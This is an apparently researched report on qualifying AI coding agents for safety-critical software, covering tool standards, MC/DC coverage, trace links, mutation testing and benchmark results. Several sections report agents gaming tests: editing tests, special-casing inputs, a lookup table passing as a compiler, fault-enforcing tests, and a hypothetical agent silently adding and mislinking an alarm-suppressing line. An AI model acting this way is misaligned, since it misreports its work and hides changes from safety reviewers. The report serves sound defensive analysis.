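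A project that freezes its agent's model has to qualify the agent again to adopt a better one. IEC 61508 requires qualification of each new tool version, but accepts evidence from an earlier version if the new one is unlikely to contain significant new, unknown faults. A compiler maker can support that claim by listing the source lines it changed. Retraining can change all of a model's parameters at once, and the supplier has no comparable list. *Foundation Models for Software Engineering of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) describes requalification as lengthy and expensive, and proposes adapting the standards, for example by requiring teams to monitor a model's confidence as it generates code. Confidence could help direct reviewers to doubtful code, but it may also be high when the model has misinterpreted a term such as "locked".

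Repeatable output is also largely achievable. A language model writes one small piece of text, called a token, at a time. It calculates how likely each possible token is and normally picks one of the likelier ones at random, but a company can make it always pick the most likely one. Small rounding differences can still change the choice. These depend on the hardware and on how many requests the computer processes together, so the company has to keep both the same. An agent also reads files, error messages and dates as it works, and these must be the same in each run.

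Repeatability lets engineers reproduce a failure and investigate it, but it does not make the agent predictable. A model may produce the same wrong code every time for one wording of a requirement, and correct code for another. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) makes the general point that repeatability is not validation, and that validation evidence is not in itself formal qualification.

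A list of known faults is harder to produce. A compiler fault belongs to a particular construct, which engineers can forbid. An agent's faults may depend on how a requirement is phrased, which other files it has read and how long the session has run, so there may be nothing specific to forbid. A company can instead measure how often the agent fails. To be 95% confident that a reviewing agent misses fewer than one fault in 1,000, engineers would need it to catch about 3,000 planted faults in a row. The statistics are the same as for failure-free flight hours, which Tan also cites. As with error seeding, the planted faults must resemble the real ones. The result applies only to the configuration tested, so a new model would have to pass the same 3,000-fault test.

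Nobody seems able to supply complete operational requirements for a general-purpose coding agent, because its input is ordinary language and its task is to write the right program for whatever the user asks. Engineers cannot specify the right output for every input, so they cannot test the agent against a full specification. They can narrow the task enough to specify it, for example to converting a table of alarm limits into C. But once they can state the exact output for every table, they can usually write a conventional generator, which will be much easier to qualify. The same problem arises when an agent judges test results. If each test has an exact expected value, a twenty-line program can do the comparison. An agent is useful when the criterion is vague, such as whether a motor speeds up "smoothly", but then nobody can fully specify what its verdict should be.

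TQL-5 requires only that a tool meet the needs of one project, so engineers could write modest requirements for an agent. For example, they could require it to flag any function whose comments contradict its code, and test it on an agreed sample of cases. A regulator might accept this for a secondary check, but would find it much harder to accept for an agent whose review replaced an engineer's, because that agent would have to find every departure from the low-level requirements, and no sample covers all of those.

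### Trusting the checkers instead

If the agent cannot be made trustworthy enough to qualify, a company can leave it unqualified and qualify the tools that check it. *An AI-Based Toolchain Vision for Developing Safety Critical and Compliant Systems* (Slotosch, 2025) applies this approach to software development under Part 6 of ISO 26262. AI tools design the architecture, write the code and test cases, and carry out reviews, with minimal human intervention. Slotosch classifies each AI tool and validates its output with conventional measures, such as static analysis and code coverage. Users can substitute different AI models at different stages.

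Validas, which Slotosch co-founded, applies similar logic in its advice on AI inside products. It says that the tools used to train a model can often be TCL1, because later checks catch their mistakes, while the tools that do the checking typically need TCL3 and full qualification. A coding agent would correspond to the training tool, and a static analyser to the checking tool.

The argument works well for errors that the conventional tools can detect. A static analyser can find a read past the end of an array regardless of who wrote the code, and a coverage tool can find a branch that no test reaches. Neither can detect a misread requirement, such as code that checks that the landing gear is locked but not that it is down. To put the agent in TCL1, the company would have to show that its process very probably catches each important kind of error, including misread requirements. Catching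 those requires an independent review or a test whose expected result came from someone who understood the requirement. If AI tools also write the tests and do the reviews, TD1 is hard to justify, and a cautious assessor would grade the agent by the errors least likely to be caught.

Slotosch acknowledges that the concept is mainly theoretical and lacks practical experience, and presents it as a challenge for AI in safety-critical work rather than a breakthrough in tools. The design is a sensible way to reduce human checking, but it does not yet show how much of that checking a company could safely remove.

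Tan tried a similar arrangement on an engineering drawing rather than software. An AI model wrote a program that generated the geometry of part of an aircraft wing, and conventional software compared the result with criteria fixed in advance. The geometry passed all 23 checks at the first attempt. Established tools, not AI, then calculated the stresses. Some stresses looked acceptable, but there was too little evidence that the calculation was precise enough, so the process referred those criteria to an engineer instead of passing them. This was a single run by the framework's own author, who does not claim that it shows the wing or the whole process to be safe.

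Tan also distinguishes whether a checker correctly applies its formal criteria from whether those criteria capture everything in the original requirement. Tool qualification deals mainly with the first question.

None of the three tool schemes directly accounts for a tool's autonomy. *Culture Clashes*, an analysis of language models in safety-critical engineering, classifies uses of the models by autonomy, impact, and how observable the resulting artefact is. The last two roughly correspond to tool impact and error detection in ISO 26262. Autonomy matters separately because an agent that makes fifty design choices between reviews gives the reviewer more to check at each review than one that stops after each choice.

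### What the certificates certify

Toolmakers often advertise certificates from TÜV, a group of German inspection companies. A certificate saves users work, but it does not qualify the tool for every project. EL-Sayed notes that the developers who use a tool are responsible for qualifying it, although vendors can supply much of the evidence.

Qt Group's code coverage tool, Coco, is certified for verifying safety-related software up to ASIL D, SIL 4 and class C. MathWorks' HDL Coder, which generates hardware designs from models, is certified for all ASILs, and MathWorks supplies workflow documents and test suites with it. Vector sells a similar kit for its testing product, VectorCAST. The TÜV certificates and reports for VectorCAST are based on documented, application-specific verification workflows. A user who departs from the workflow can no longer rely on the certificate in the same way.

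These certificates are for conventional tools. There seems to be no public certificate for an AI system that writes code, and vendors that add AI features tend to keep them away from the functions that users must trust. Qt Group's code analyser Axivion makes its findings available to AI tools but does not use AI in its own analysis, and the company says this makes it viable for work under ISO 26262, IEC 61508 and DO-330. VectorCAST 2026 can use AI to create tests, but according to eeNews Europe, AI-generated output goes through the same verification as human-written code. A buyer who sees "TÜV certified" on a product with an AI assistant should ask which functions, versions and workflows the certificate covers.

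### The revision of DO-330

The 2011 edition of DO-330 is still current. RTCA's *Terms of Reference* (2024) for its software committee, SC-240, did not include a revision of DO-330, but called for a report on which documents the committee should write or update. The committee proposed in December 2025 that DO-330 be updated, and RTCA approved new terms of reference. SC-240 is working with EUROCAE's group WG-117, and EUROCAE's *Aviation Software Standards* lists a target date of 30 June 2029 for the European version, ED-215A.

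It is unclear whether the revision will cover AI tools. Neither EUROCAE's list of deliverables, which gives only the title and date, nor RTCA's account of the approval mentions AI. EUROCAE's *Technical Work Programme* (2026) assigns a separate group, WG-114, to set standards for AI embedded in aircraft and ground equipment. An agent that writes ordinary flight software could therefore fall outside both groups' work.

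The scope could still grow. EUROCAE's *Report on plans for deliverables and future work* (2025), which identifies the documents to update, is meant to be revised periodically. According to RTCA's *2025 Year-In-Review* (2026), members at its AI workshops recommended several papers on machine learning, one of which would probably cover using it to link high-level requirements to low-level ones. That would be using AI as a development tool, though for a more modest task than writing the code. Even if the revision addresses agents, EASA and the FAA would have to recognise it before applicants could rely on it, so aircraft projects that start now will have to make their case under the 2011 edition.

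## What do traceability and coverage show when an agent writes both code and tests?

Engineers use trace links and coverage analysis to look for requirements that the software does not meet and code that no requirement calls for. Trace links record the connections between requirements, code and tests, and coverage analysis measures which code the tests run.

Traceability and coverage are most informative when the code and the tests come from separate readings of the requirements. If the code and tests disagree, at least one is wrong or incomplete. When one agent writes the code, the tests and the trace links, they may agree only because the agent derived one from another.

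Traceability and coverage do not measure quality, even when people apply them carefully. In *Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance*, Zrelli, Misson and colleagues (2025) worked to Level B objectives on software that steers a drone away from other aircraft. They linked every high-level requirement to a system requirement, but the links could not show that the requirements were good enough. When they modelled the requirements mathematically, they found a case in which the drone identified a threat but did nothing to avoid it. One requirement did not specify when a manoeuvre should start, and another did not specify which of several threats took priority.

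### Three measures of coverage

DO-178C requires no structural coverage at Level D and more at each level above it. The last column applies each coverage measure to the landing gear warning.

| Measure | Required at | What the tests must do | Tests needed for the gear warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | A, B, C | Run every statement | 1 |
| Decision coverage | A, B | Make every decision come out both true and false | 2 |
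| MC/DC | A | Also show that each condition can change the outcome by itself | 5 |

The gear warning is one line of C with one decision, A and B and (C or D). Any test runs the line, so one test gives full statement coverage. Two tests are enough for decision coverage. For example, one could have the aircraft at 500 ft with the gear not locked and the throttle idle, and the other could change only the altitude, to 2,000 ft, but a program that didn't check the gear would pass both.

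Four conditions have 16 combinations of true and false. Five of them are enough for MC/DC:

| Test | A: below 800 ft | B: gear not locked | C: throttle idle | D: landing flaps set | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T | T | T | F | Yes |
| 2 | F | T | T | F | No |
| 3 | T | F | T | F | No |
| 4 | T | T | F | F | No |
| 5 | T | T | F | T | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in altitude and have different outcomes, so altitude alone can change the outcome. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for the gear, 1 and 4 for the throttle, and 4 and 5 for the flaps. The program that ignores the gear fails test 3.

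Four conditions need at least five tests. Each condition needs a pair of tests that differ only in that condition. If a tester builds the set pair by pair, the first pair takes two tests and each later pair adds at least one, because returning to an earlier test would mean switching a condition back, and each condition changes in only one pair. In general, n conditions need at least n + 1 tests. For ten conditions, that minimum is 11, compared with the 1,024 tests needed to try every combination.

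A program can pass these five tests and still contain a serious fault. Suppose the programmer leaves out the inner brackets, so that the warning sounds whenever the landing flaps are set. The flaps are set only in test 5, where the warning should sound anyway, so the faulty program passes all five tests and a coverage tool would report 100% MC/DC. The other three possible five-test sets for this decision all include a case with the flaps set and no warning due, so any of them would catch the fault.

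Coverage also depends on how the programmer lays out the code. An agent might calculate "C or D" in one statement and "A and B" in another, then combine them in a third. Four tests then give full MC/DC: TTTF, TTFF, FTFT and TFTF. None of them checks that the landing flaps can set off the warning without the throttle, because the aircraft is too high in the only test with the flaps set. Mats Heimdahl and colleagues studied this dependence on program structure in 2008, long before people could ask an agent to rearrange code to improve its coverage report.

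Tests can reach full MC/DC without an agent or even a requirement. *An Efficient Algorithm for Generating Minimal Unique-Cause MC/DC Test cases* (2025) covers decisions like this one, in which each condition appears once. *EQ-Robin* (2025) generates several minimal sets for the same decision to handle constraints on the inputs. Both methods choose the inputs, but the correct output for each input still has to come from the requirements.

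### A branch nobody asked for

Suppose the agent decides that repeated warnings would annoy the crew, and adds a line:

`if (warn && warned_before) warn = 0;`

The program sets `warned_before` when a warning ends. On a first approach with the wheels up, the crew hears the alarm and goes around for another attempt, opening the throttle and raising the flaps. If they come back with the wheels still up, the alarm stays silent.

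A tester working from the requirements doesn't know about this line. If each of the five tests starts the program afresh, `warned_before` is never true, so the program never executes `warn = 0` and the coverage report shows a gap. Statement coverage is enough to reveal this gap, even at Level C. If the tester runs the five in order without restarting, test 1 sounds the alarm, test 2 ends it, and test 5 fails because the alarm does not sound. Either way, somebody has to look at the line. They can delete it or record it as a derived requirement, which sends it to the safety engineers.

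Suppose the agent writes the tests from its own code. It sees from the line that it needs a case with `warned_before` set to true, and writes a test with silence as the expected result. The test passes and all three coverage measures reach 100%, which removes the gap that made the first report useful. The alarm still does not sound on the second approach.

Trace links can fail in the same way if the agent writes them afterwards. If the agent is asked to link all code to requirements, it can link the new line to the gear-warning requirement, since both concern the gear warning. Or it can write a low-level requirement to "suppress repeated gear warnings" and name the gear-warning requirement as its parent. The links then have no gaps in either direction, and the safety engineers never see the new requirement because the agent did not mark it as derived.

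A reviewer can catch this by checking, for each link, whether the software would still meet the requirement without the linked code, as it would without this line. But a large program has thousands of links, and this check takes much longer than confirming that a link exists.

### How well coverage predicts fault detection

In 2014, Laura Inozemtseva and Reid Holmes tested whether coverage predicts how well tests detect faults. They assembled 31,000 sets of tests for five large Java programs, measured the coverage of each set, and counted how many artificial faults it detected. Larger sets had higher coverage and found more faults. But among sets of the same size, the correlation between coverage and fault detection was only low to moderate, and stricter coverage measures predicted fault detection no better than simple ones.

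In a 2015 paper, Gregory Gay and colleagues studied tests generated to reach coverage targets, including MC/DC. Random tests often found as many faults as the same number of these generated tests, and sometimes more. Coverage worked better for selecting from existing tests. Random tests selected this way found up to 13.5% more faults than tests generated to reach the target. This supports DO-178C's use of coverage as a check on tests written for another reason. It is also a reason not to tell an agent to "get coverage to 100%".

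A test that runs a faulty line reveals the fault only if it also checks for the right result. *The Foundation Cracks* (2025) examined bugs in software libraries for language models. In 25.9% of cases, the existing tests ran every faulty line but missed the bug because their checks were too weak or wrong. These libraries are very different from flight software, and many of their tests check only properties such as the size or type of a result. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025), a review of 178 publications, finds that the gap between coverage and fault detection persists when models write the tests.

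Models also have trouble reaching MC/DC from requirements. *AI-Driven Test Case Generation from Natural Language Requirements* (2026) summarises an experiment by Korraprolu and colleagues, in which six general-purpose models wrote tests for 25 requirements. On average, the tests achieved 78.9% decision coverage but only 43.9% MC/DC. The gaps are still useful for engineers to investigate, because some might be unrequested branches. If a project instead shows the agent the code and tells it to fill the gaps, MC/DC will rise, but nobody will learn why the gaps were there.

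### Tests written from faulty code

In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) measured what happens when a model writes tests from faulty code. They took 145 past changes to three open-source Python projects and planted small faults, such as a different comparison or constant, in and around the changed code. They kept only faults that the project's own tests missed but that some other test could detect. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, then wrote tests to cover the changed lines. It saw the code from before the change and the faulty code after it, but not the correct version of the changed code.

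Depending on the project, 8.4% to 16.9% of the resulting tests *enforced* the fault, meaning they passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code. Only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed the fault. Most of the rest gave the same result on both versions. In one case, the planted fault reversed a check for a missing setting, so an ordinary call caused an error, and the model wrote a test that treated the error as correct.

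In practice, even the few tests that revealed faults would probably be lost, because test generators normally keep a test only if it passes on the existing code. Charoosaei and colleagues had to relax this rule to count those tests. The harmful tests last much longer. After the later project changes that the researchers tracked, 83% to 91% of them still enforced their faults. An engineer who corrected one of these faults would see a test fail, and an agent told to make all the tests pass might put the fault back.

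A stronger model would probably find more of the faults, since some code looks wrong to any reader. It still could not determine whether 800 ft was the right limit if the code was its only source. Peter Seres of Astra Labs, a German company that sells assurance software, gives an extreme example in *Safety-Critical Software Process Assurance using LLMs* (2025). In it, a test of a temperature conversion covers the function but can never fail, because it gets its expected answer by calling the same function again.

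### How accurate are trace links made by a model?

Banerjee, Abualhaija and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Requirement-to-Code Traceability Through Single-Agent and Multi-Agent Approaches*, note that AI-generated code usually comes without explicit links to the requirements or instructions behind it. They tested whether GPT-5 could add the links later. They used three Java projects for which correct links were already available, and had the model decide which files implement each requirement. The aerospace project had 57 requirements, 184 files and 393 true links. Its results were:

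| How GPT-5 looked for links | True links found, of 393 | False links |
|---|---|---|
| A search picks 20 similar files, then the model judges each one | 95 | 111 |
| The model reads all the code and reports links cautiously | 101 | 126 |
| The model reads all the code and reports every plausible link | 274 | 1,225 |
| Two copies argue for and against links, and a third decides | 198 | 554 |

The most thorough method still missed 119 links, and about four in five of the 1,499 links it proposed were false. A person would have to check all 1,499, which is about 14% of the possible pairs of requirement and file. That is much less work than checking every pair, so the method could still help a reviewer. On the other two projects, the same method found more of the true links, about 86%, but on one of them an even larger share of its proposals were false. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and newer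 models may do better. *TraceLLM* (2026) reports finding roughly 60% to 70% of links with carefully designed prompts, and it also concludes that this is not enough without human oversight.

Banerjee and colleagues treat a missed link as worse than a false one, because finding it later may mean searching all the code. But a false link is worse when the aim is to find unrequested code, because it makes that code look as if somebody asked for it. If a link is missing, requested code looks unjustified, so somebody investigates and finds the requirement. With 1,499 proposed links among 184 files, each file has about eight on average, and few files would look unrequested. *TraceLLM* notes that some practitioners worry more about false links, particularly in safety-critical work.

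Links to whole files also hide small additions. The line that silences repeated warnings would probably be in the same file as the warning. A link from that file to the gear-warning requirement would be correct but would not reveal the extra line.

*ReqToCode* (2026) points out that all these methods recover links after the code is written, and proposes building the links into the structure of the code instead. An agent could record a link whenever it writes a function, while it is still working from the requirement. These links should be more accurate than reconstructed ones. This doesn't solve the problem of the silenced alarm, because the agent added that line while working on the gear-warning requirement and would link the line to that requirement.

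### Code fitted to the tests

Agents can also do the reverse and fit the code to the tests. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) changed tests in existing programming benchmarks to contradict the written specification. For example, a test for a function that finds prime numbers might require it to report that 7 is not prime. They told the models to follow the specification, so any model that passed had cheated. GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks from real software projects in which one expected value was wrong, but only 2.9% of the short programming puzzles. Some models edited the tests, and others added a special case for the tested input.

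Those models are now more than a year old. In November 2026, *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) found special-cased code on the same kind of puzzles in 21.7% of runs by Claude Sonnet 5.5, 2.8% by Opus 5.5 and 1.7% by Haiku 5.5.

Impossible tests measure how an agent behaves when honest work cannot succeed, but a project is more likely to have correct tests that do not check everything. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 30 larger tasks, from a text parser to an operating system. The agents could see tests of each feature by itself, but not the tests that combined those features as the specification required. They passed nearly all the visible tests but did much worse on the hidden ones, and the largest gaps between the two pass rates grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size.

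In one run, an agent had to write a C compiler. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table, and wrote a program that looked them up. The program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. An earlier attempt in the same run was a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the system discarded it because its visible score was lower.

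Coverage would probably not have exposed the lookup table, because a few lines of code can search a table of any size, and any test that uses the table runs those lines. It would probably not expose a special case written for one test either, since that test runs the special case's code.

Deliberate tricks like this were rare in *SpecBench*. More often, the agent wrote a separate piece of code for each feature, and the pieces did not work together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. This is because it could join two tables and group results, but could not group the results of a join. Safety projects could easily have the same problem. If each requirement links to one passing test, the trace links are complete, but nobody has tested what happens when two requirements apply at once.

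Fitting code to tests can also look like reasonable engineering. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), which calls this "visible-test overfitting", describes an agent repairing a date library. The agent noticed that the tests used the default settings but needed different arithmetic, so it added a branch that checked for those defaults. A reviewer might well accept such a branch without knowing that it came from a test rather than the specification.

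More tests help only sometimes. When Zhao and colleagues let the agents see tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 for a database but grew by 25 points for the C compiler. Clear instructions take less work. Zhong and colleagues told models to stop and report faulty tests instead of shaping code around them, which cut GPT-5's cheating on one set of puzzles from 92% to 1%. With the same instructions, another OpenAI model, o3, still cheated 33% of the time, so a project should measure the effect on its own agent.

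### Tests the agent has not seen

The most direct remedy is for a person or a separate agent to write the tests from the requirements without seeing the code. Ma (2026), in *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, tried this with five models and ten real bugs. The models' expected results agreed more with the requirement than with the program. This evidence is encouraging but weak, partly because it covers only ten bugs. Ma also wrote each requirement from the correction to the bug, so it described exactly the behaviour at issue, which real requirements seldom do.

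Writing tests without seeing the code takes longer, partly because engineers must first settle the program's inputs, outputs and units for the test writer. If a requirement does not specify what should happen at exactly 800 ft, the test writer has to ask, whereas a writer with the code could look up what the program does. Asking delays the project but also exposes a gap in the requirement.

Coding agents also do better work when they have tests to run. Zhong and colleagues found that hiding the tests cut cheating to almost nothing but lowered the agents' success on ordinary tasks. Letting the agents read the tests but not change them restored that success, though the agents could still write special cases to pass the tests.

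A project can get most of both benefits with two sets of tests. The agent uses one set while it works, and may add its own tests to it. The project keeps the other set hidden and measures coverage only with that set. If the hidden tests leave part of the code uncovered, the report should go to an engineer, not the agent. If a hidden test fails, the project can tell the agent which requirement the code violated, but not the exact input. This still reveals some information about the hidden tests, so the project will need new ones after many rounds.

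The hidden tests also have to be out of the agent's reach. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports how often, during training, models looked for answers or hidden tests outside the task's own materials. On a large group of coding tasks, the new model succeeded and earned a reward in about 0.06% of attempts, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier models. But on tasks it shared with other recent models, a classifier flagged roughly 20% to 28% of each model's runs for trying. Keeping the tests on a separate computer is therefore safer than keeping them in a folder the agent is told not to open.

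Hidden tests do not help if the requirement is wrong, as when "down and locked" becomes "locked". They may also miss a misread requirement if the agents that write the code and the tests tend to make the same mistakes.

### Mutation testing

*Mutation testing* measures how well tests detect small mistakes. A tool makes one small change to the code, such as replacing `<` with `<=`, and reruns the tests. If they all pass, they do not distinguish the two versions. For the gear warning, only a test at exactly 800 ft can detect this change, and the five MC/DC tests need not include one. Mutation testing can therefore expose weak tests that coverage misses, including tests that run the code without checking the result.

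It takes a lot of work, though. Charoosaei and colleagues generated 60,780 altered versions for their 145 changes, or about 420 per change. Of those they could run, the projects' own tests missed between 41% and 84%. With up to eight attempts at each missed version, a model wrote tests that detected 41% to 72% of them. The remainder includes versions that behave the same as the original, which no test can detect, and no general method can identify all of these. For a safety-critical program, an engineer might have to examine each remaining version by hand.

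Mutation testing also treats the present code as correct. If the tool deletes the line that silences repeated warnings, the agent's test fails, which counts in the test's favour. Mutation testing is therefore useful for finding weaknesses in tests that somebody wrote from the requirements, but it can give a high score to tests that confirm the wrong behaviour if an agent wrote them from its own code.

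### Which records to keep

The finished code and tests do not show whether the agent wrote the tests from the requirements or from the code, so checking this requires a record of how the agent worked. At a European Space Agency conference in September 2025, Seres proposed that projects mark and trace every AI-generated artefact, including requirements, tests and documents, record whether someone has reviewed it, and describe their use of language models in their software assurance plans. Seres argues that without these measures, projects would have to qualify the models under DO-330, which he considers infeasible at present. He accepts that the extra reviews cost money but expects continuous automated checking to offset this. Astra Labs sells a product for such checking, and his slides give no measurements of the savings.

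The proposal to mark artefacts is sound, but marking is most useful when people write most of the artefacts and need to know which ones to treat differently. If an agent writes nearly all of them, nearly all will have the same mark. It would help more to record, for each test, which version of the requirement the agent used, which files it had opened before writing the test, and who reviewed the result. The project could then exclude from its coverage figures any test whose author had already read the code.

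This record should come from the system that runs the agent, not from the agent's summary. Banerjee and colleagues cite research showing that the descriptions agents attach to their changes do not always match the changes. A log of opened files takes little storage space, and a short program can check it. Reading everything an agent wrote during months of work would be impractical, so the full logs would mainly help in investigating a fault.

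DO-178C does not settle whether instructions to an agent are *life-cycle data*, the records that a project must keep under control. It describes life-cycle data broadly, as data that plan, direct, explain, define or record the work, or provide evidence of it. Instructions to an agent direct the work, so they seem to qualify. Projects also already record the compiler version as part of their development environment, and the model version is similar. Against this, projects do not keep every conversation between engineers, and the code must pass its reviews and tests whatever the instructions were.

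A reasonable compromise is to keep the instructions, model version and logs under the lighter of DO-178C's two levels of control, which protects records from unauthorised changes without requiring a formal process for each revision. Instructions that determine the product's behaviour need stricter treatment. If an engineer tells the agent to "avoid nagging the crew", that instruction belongs with the other requirements, where the safety engineers will see it.

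## How good is the safety-critical code that AI writes?

Coding agents can now usually write a small embedded program that works if they can test it on realistic hardware. It is much less clear how they compare with experienced engineers on safety-critical software. Most studies use short programs, and several count broken coding rules instead of faults.

The usual rules come from MISRA, which began in the British car industry and publishes guidelines for C and C++. They ban constructs that are ambiguous or whose behaviour the language does not define, and a static analyser can check code against many of the rules in seconds. Engineers must follow a *required* rule or justify the exception in writing, and they should normally follow an *advisory* rule.

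### What rule counts measure

Umer (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models (LLMs)*, asked five chat models for C++ programs that calculate checksums and are "100% compliant" with MISRA. A checksum is a number that lets a computer detect whether a message has changed in transit. The programs were 52 to 69 lines long, and each had between 13 and 67 MISRA violations. DeepSeek's program had the fewest violations but did not compile.

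Those models, including GPT-4o, are now outdated, but ChatGPT's 18 violations still show that a total can mean little. Sixteen were on two lines of test code, and twelve of those were on a single line listing eight sample bytes. There, the analyser objected to storing constants of a wider type as bytes, although every constant fitted. One of the other two violations was a missing type conversion in a checksum function, which ChatGPT corrected when Umer pointed it out.

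In *Comparative Analysis of the Commonly Used Code Generated by Large Language Models*, Öztop (2026) gave six models more detailed specifications for two programs in December 2025. One was CRC16, a checksum that takes a few lines of simple arithmetic. The other was COBS, which re-encodes a message without zero bytes so that a zero can mark its end. COBS is harder because the program has to keep track of positions in memory. Each model wrote each program three times.

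The CRC16 programs averaged between 0.3 and 2.3 violations, depending on the model, and 16 of the 18 worked first time. The COBS results were worse:

| Model | Average violations | Programs that worked first time, of 3 | What it wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 1.0 | 1 | Encoder |
| Gemini | 3.0 | 2 (the third after a fix to make it compile) | Encoder |
| ChatGPT | 5.3 | 3 | Encoder and decoder |
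| DeepSeek | 9.7 | 2 (the third had a fault in its test code) | Encoder |
| GitHub Copilot | 9.7 | 2 | Encoder |
| Microsoft Copilot | 15.3 | 2 | Encoder and decoder |

Öztop calls this a "compliance paradox", in which the cleanest code often fails and working code breaks more rules. The evidence is weak because it comes mainly from three programs by Claude. Gemini's code was the second cleanest and worked after one small fix, while Microsoft Copilot's broke the most rules and still failed once.

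The kinds of violation are more informative than a simple count, which gives minor and dangerous violations the same weight. Of the 132 COBS violations, 68 were of one advisory rule, that a function should have a single exit. The models tended to return early when they found a problem such as a full buffer, which is common practice in ordinary C. The most dangerous violations involved pointers that could reach invalid memory. There were only three of these, all in decoders, although the prompt had asked only for an encoder.

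### Comparisons with engineers' code

Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues (2026), in *Generation and Verification*, compared generated code with production code from AUMOVIO, a car parts supplier. They gave models the requirements and interfaces for 822 functions that engineers had written, then ran simple pattern checkers on both versions, using rules inspired by MISRA and the car industry's AUTOSAR standard.

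In C, the engineers' code averaged 2.45 coding violations per function, and the models' averages ranged from 1.22 to 1.80. In C++, the engineers' code had fewer violations than the models' code, averaging 0.84 per function compared with 1.25 to 2.88.

These results do not show that the models write safer C. The models routinely check that a pointer is valid before using it. An engineer often omits this check because the calling function has already made it, but the checker analyzes one function at a time and counts the omission as a violation. As Zinovyeva and colleagues point out, the extra checks take up memory and complicate timing analysis. They can also make structural coverage harder to achieve, since no normal test can reach a branch for a condition that never occurs. A model can improve its score by adding such checks everywhere without making the product any safer. The researchers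 did not compile the generated functions or test whether they worked.

*Contract Based Verification of Non-functional Requirements for Embedded Automotive C Code* (2026) applied stronger checks to AI-written versions of two modules from Scania trucks. One module warns the driver when the power steering fluid is low, and the other blocks the gearbox valves when the engine might run too fast. Models wrote both modules from the requirements. The researchers then compiled the code, checked it against MISRA, checked how it called other modules, and tried to prove mathematically that it met a formal specification.

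For the gearbox module, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote code that passed every check. Scania's own code failed the MISRA check, with six violations of required rules. Four were missing braces, which the researchers believe Scania's adapted version of the rules allows.

On the steering module, by contrast, Scania's code did better than Sonnet's. The proof tool confirmed all 80 conditions it generated for Scania's 88-line program. It timed out after ten minutes on each of Sonnet's versions, which were about twice as long and also failed the MISRA check. A timeout leaves the company without a proof that the code is correct, though it does not show that the code is wrong. The study reports only six runs, selected from a larger number, so it shows that such results are possible but not how common they are.

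The broadest comparison with human code covers general Linux programs rather than safety-critical software. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (Shafique, Miller and Heymann, 2026) used Claude Code with the Opus 4.8 model to write new versions of ten programs, including `grep` and `make`, from their manuals. It then compared the new and standard versions by feeding them large amounts of random input, a method called fuzz testing. The agent's versions were typically as reliable as the human ones, and often more so. They had fewer memory errors but were more likely to hang, for example in an endless loop.

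This is good evidence that agents can write robust C, since the human versions were release-quality programs. It is more limited as evidence of safety, because random input exposes crashes and hangs but not wrong answers. A hang is also more serious in a flight control computer, which has to produce a new command many times a second, than on a desktop, where the user can close the program. The result reflects a careful process as well as the model. Agents listed the required behaviours and wrote tests before any code, other agents reviewed the design, and a person settled the ambiguities in the manuals.

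### Does the program work on the device?

Embedded code can compile and pass review, then fail because it sends the wrong bit to a sensor. Researchers have therefore begun to run generated code on simulated or real hardware.

In *Generating Automotive Code*, Kirchner and Knoll (2025) had a small model with 7 billion parameters write adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one in front. Over three runs, the model needed an average of 16.3 attempts to pass the static checks and unit tests, and the unit tests accounted for about half of those attempts. In a driving simulator, all three finished versions stayed about 10 metres behind the other car, as the researchers had specified. At 100 km/h, 10 metres is a gap of about a third of a second, so a fixed 10-metre target suits only slow traffic, regardless of how well the code meets it.

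Current models do far better. *EmbedGym* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, on 598 tasks for small microcontrollers, such as reading sensors and driving motors. Hidden tests changed each finished program's inputs and checked its outputs at set times. When the models had only a compiler, 99.7% of their programs compiled, but 19.9% of those failed the tests. When the models could also run their programs on simulated hardware, change the sensor readings and press the buttons, the overall pass rate rose from 79.9% to 89.1%. GPT-6.1 Sol reached 98.2%.

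Letting the agents run the program and read its printed output, without changing any inputs, added less than one percentage point. In one task, for example, a program had to measure both ultraviolet and ordinary light, but it set a control bit wrongly, so the ultraviolet reading was always zero. Zero is a normal reading indoors, so the printed output didn't reveal the mistake. The agent found it only after it simulated ultraviolet light and the reading stayed at zero.

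In 43% of the remaining failures, the fault had already appeared in the agent's own simulation, but the agent overlooked it. In another 35%, the agent had tried only normal inputs and never the case that failed. Safety functions exist largely to handle abnormal cases, so a project should not count an agent's own test runs as evidence that those cases are covered.

Zhao and colleagues also loaded 60 of the programs onto real boards, and 59 behaved as they had in the simulator. The exception was a faulty compass program that failed in the simulator but worked on the real board. The board had a copy of the original compass chip that did not enforce a restriction in the original's data sheet. A company that tested only on that board would have approved the program, and the fault might have appeared when the company bought chips from another supplier.

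Most EmbedGym tasks involve gadgets. *Closed-Loop Evaluation of LLM Agents for Embedded Software Development* (García-Carrasco, García-Carrasco et al., 2026) uses five control problems that are closer to real safety functions. In one, the program regulates the pressure in a vessel with a door. It must never run the compressor while the vent is open, and it must keep the vent open until the pressure and door sensors have both sent valid readings. Each model attempted each problem three times and did its own testing before submitting a program.

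GPT-5.4 passed 14 of 15 attempts, and the best model small enough to run on a single graphics card passed 9. GPT-5.4's one failure was on the hardest problem, which involves a filter tank that has to go through several timed stages and restart if something disturbs it. No other model solved that problem in this setting.

Passing 14 times out of 15 is impressive for an agent, but it is almost no evidence of safety. The 95% confidence interval for the pass rate runs from 70% to 99%, and even 15 passes out of 15 would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 18%. Newer models may well solve all five problems every time, and the benchmark would then be too small to tell them apart, let alone to support a claim about rare faults.

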